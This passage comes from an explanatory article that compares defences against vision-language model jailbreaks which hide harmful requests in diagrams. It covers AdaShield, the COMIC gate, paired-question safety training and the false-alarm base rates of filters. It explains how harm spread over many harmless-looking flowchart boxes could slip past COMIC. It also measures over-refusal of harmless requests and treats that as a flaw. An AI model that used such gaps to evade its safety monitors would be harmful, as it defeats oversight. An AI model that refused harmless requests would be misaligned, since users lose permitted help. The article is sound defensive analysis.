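AdaShield's near-perfect result for Gemini also comes from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. Tan and colleagues found that AdaShield left newer Gemini models vulnerable to comics, so it might not do nearly as well on the dense graphs with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

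Luo and colleagues blame structural cognitive overload instead. If they are right, the instruction should help more as the graphs get simpler, but they don't report that test. They also don't report how the instruction affected responses to harmless graphs. AdaShield may have prevented more harm partly by making the models more likely to refuse any request.

Running both instructions on both sets of diagrams, along with harmless diagrams of similar complexity, would settle much of this. Without an added safeguard, nearly all the models in DUAL-Bench almost never refused to describe a harmless instruction, so any increase in refusals on the harmless diagrams would be easy to detect.

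### Tying the decision to part of the image

A typed message such as "explain step 3" is harmless until the model finds step 3 in the image. COMIC, the gate that Oaphy and colleagues proposed in August 2026, therefore judges what the user wants done together with the part of the image it would be done to. It uses fixed rules and existing tools rather than a newly trained classifier:

1. Work out the requested operation, such as summarising or translating, and whether the message refers to a particular part of the image.
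2. Use OCR and an object-finding tool to list the parts it might refer to.
3. Keep the five most plausible parts and estimate how unsafe the operation would be on each.
4. Block the request if any of the five seems unsafe, or if the evidence is too poor to tell.

If pᵢ is the estimated risk for part i and q is the quality of the evidence, the gate forwards a request only when

max(p₁, …, p₅) < τₛ and q ≥ τ_q

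where τₛ and τ_q are thresholds that the researchers fixed on separate data.

Oaphy and colleagues tested the defence COMIC on four older open models. On 500 examples of rendered text, it lowered the attack success rate from 58.58% to 0.08% for LLaVA-1.5, and to 0.11% or less for the other three models. The paper doesn't explain how it got nonzero rates below 0.2%, which is the rate that a single harmful answer in 500 would give. On 150 examples of more varied attacks, the rates with COMIC were between 2.7% and 3.2%. Another defence, Immune, did slightly better on these examples for two of the four models.

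COMIC's gate added only about a quarter of a second per request for three of the models. The MM-Vet scores stayed the same or rose with the gate, but they are weak evidence that it doesn't hurt performance on harmless requests. MiniGPT-4's score rose from 20.0 to 24.9, and a gate that only forwards or blocks requests shouldn't improve the answers to harmless ones. Something else probably differed between the two runs.

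The paper lists the boxes of a diagram among the parts that COMIC can examine, but none of the three test sets consists of diagrams. COMIC should work well on a diagram with one openly harmful box. It is less suited to a request spread over many harmless-looking boxes, and Oaphy and colleagues name such distributed harm as a limit.

The tea flowchart, for example, has seven labels, but COMIC would keep at most five of the parts it found. If each of the five had an estimated risk of 0.1, the highest risk would also be 0.1, whatever the boxes meant together. If the typed message doesn't refer to a particular part, COMIC instead checks it with the image's extracted text or a caption, which may lose the arrows. A gate for structural encoding would have to assess the boxes and their connections together.

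### Training on the same image with two questions

*Compositional Unalignment*, from November 2026, includes a small training experiment on requests whose image and question are harmless separately but harmful together. The researchers took 700 everyday photographs from the COCO dataset and had a language model write two questions for each, one harmless and one harmful only in combination with the photograph. They paired each harmless question with a helpful answer and each harmful one with a refusal, which gave 1,400 training examples.

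Every photograph appears once with an answer and once with a refusal, so the model can't learn to refuse based on the photograph alone.

The researchers compared the result with Pragma-VL, a much larger training process that uses about 123,000 annotated items. They measured safety on SIUO, a separate collection of such requests, and over-refusal on harmless requests from VLGuard.

| Model and training | Safe answers on SIUO | Over-refusal on VLGuard |
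|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no added training | 26.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, paired questions | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, best Pragma-VL version | 61.1% | 42.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, no added training | 13.2% | 0.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, paired questions | 73.7% | 6.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, best Pragma-VL version | 68.9% | 25.0% |

Training on the paired questions gave slightly better safety scores than Pragma-VL, with far less over-refusal. However, the trained Qwen model still refused 70 of every 1,000 harmless requests, up from two before training. The comparison somewhat favours the paired questions, because the researchers designed them for the kind of harm that SIUO measures. The refusal rates are approximate because the researchers counted refusals by searching for keywords.

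The paper doesn't present these scores as proof of lasting safety. It later shows that someone with access to an open model's internals can undo much of the training.

The experiment used photographs, but its design could be adapted to flowcharts by pairing charts as well as questions. The two charts in each pair would have the same layout and typed message, but one would have harmless labels and the other harmful labels. The model would then have to read the labels instead of learning to refuse flowcharts in general.

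*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* suggests that this kind of specific training may be necessary. Five models refused harmful grounding requests less often than ordinary questions about images, by an average of 31 to 59 points depending on the subject, and safety instructions didn't close the gap. Training that included refusals of grounding requests raised the refusal rate for such requests by 64 to 85 points even on a subject left out of the training, with limited over-refusal. If the same holds for diagrams, a few thousand well-chosen training examples could help more than another safety instruction.

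### How many harmless diagrams would a filter block?

Most people who upload flowcharts have no harmful purpose, so even a small false-alarm rate can affect many of them. Suppose one diagram in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 90% of harmful diagrams but also blocks 1% of harmless ones. The table shows what would happen to a million diagrams.

| Invented figures | Harmful diagrams | Harmless diagrams |
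|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 90 | 9,999 |
| Let through | 10 | 989,901 |
| **Total** | **100** | **999,900** |

The filter blocks about 111 harmless diagrams for each harmful one it catches. If α is the share of diagrams that are harmful, t the share of harmful ones that the filter catches, and f its false-alarm rate, then

harmless diagrams blocked per harmful one caught = f(1 − α) / (tα)

Better detection would hardly change this ratio. Even if the filter caught every harmful diagram, it would still block 100 harmless ones for each harmful one. To block only one harmless diagram for each harmful one, while still catching 90% of harmful diagrams, the filter would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.009%, or one harmless diagram in 11,000.

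Showing that a filter is this accurate would take a large test. If a filter made no mistakes on 1,000 harmless flowcharts, researchers could be 95% confident only that its false-alarm rate was below about 0.3%. At that rate, it could still block 33 harmless diagrams for each harmful one.

Tan and colleagues' results include a real example of the same problem, although their judge models checked answers rather than requests. Twenty models gave 1,435 answers to ten harmless requests on sensitive subjects. People considered 45 of the answers harmful, but the automatic judges flagged 352. The judges' published error rates imply that only about 26 of those 352 were harmful, so they flagged roughly 12 harmless answers for each harmful one. This happened even though 3.1% of the answers were harmful, about 300 times the share of harmful diagrams in the invented example.

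Output filters could have this problem too. GPT-5 accurately judged the answers to Luo and colleagues' graphs, but it also had the original harmful request. A filter on a commercial service would not have that request, and nearly all the answers it checked would be harmless.

The filter blocks far fewer harmless diagrams for each harmful one it catches when harmful requests are more common. If one in 100 diagrams from accounts a provider had already flagged were harmful, the ratio would be only 1.1 to one. A provider could also send blocked diagrams to a second check with the same error rates. If the two checks made independent mistakes, about 100 harmless and 81 harmful diagrams out of the original million would stay blocked. But both checks might block diagrams because of the same alarming words in a label, and then the second would help much less.

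Providers can also make each false alarm less disruptive. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) describes a guard that can allow a request, answer it with a warning, ask for more context or refuse. When it chooses a warning, the model gives limited help and explains the risks. Someone who uploaded a bank's fraud-prevention flowchart might get less detail but would still get an explanation of the scam.
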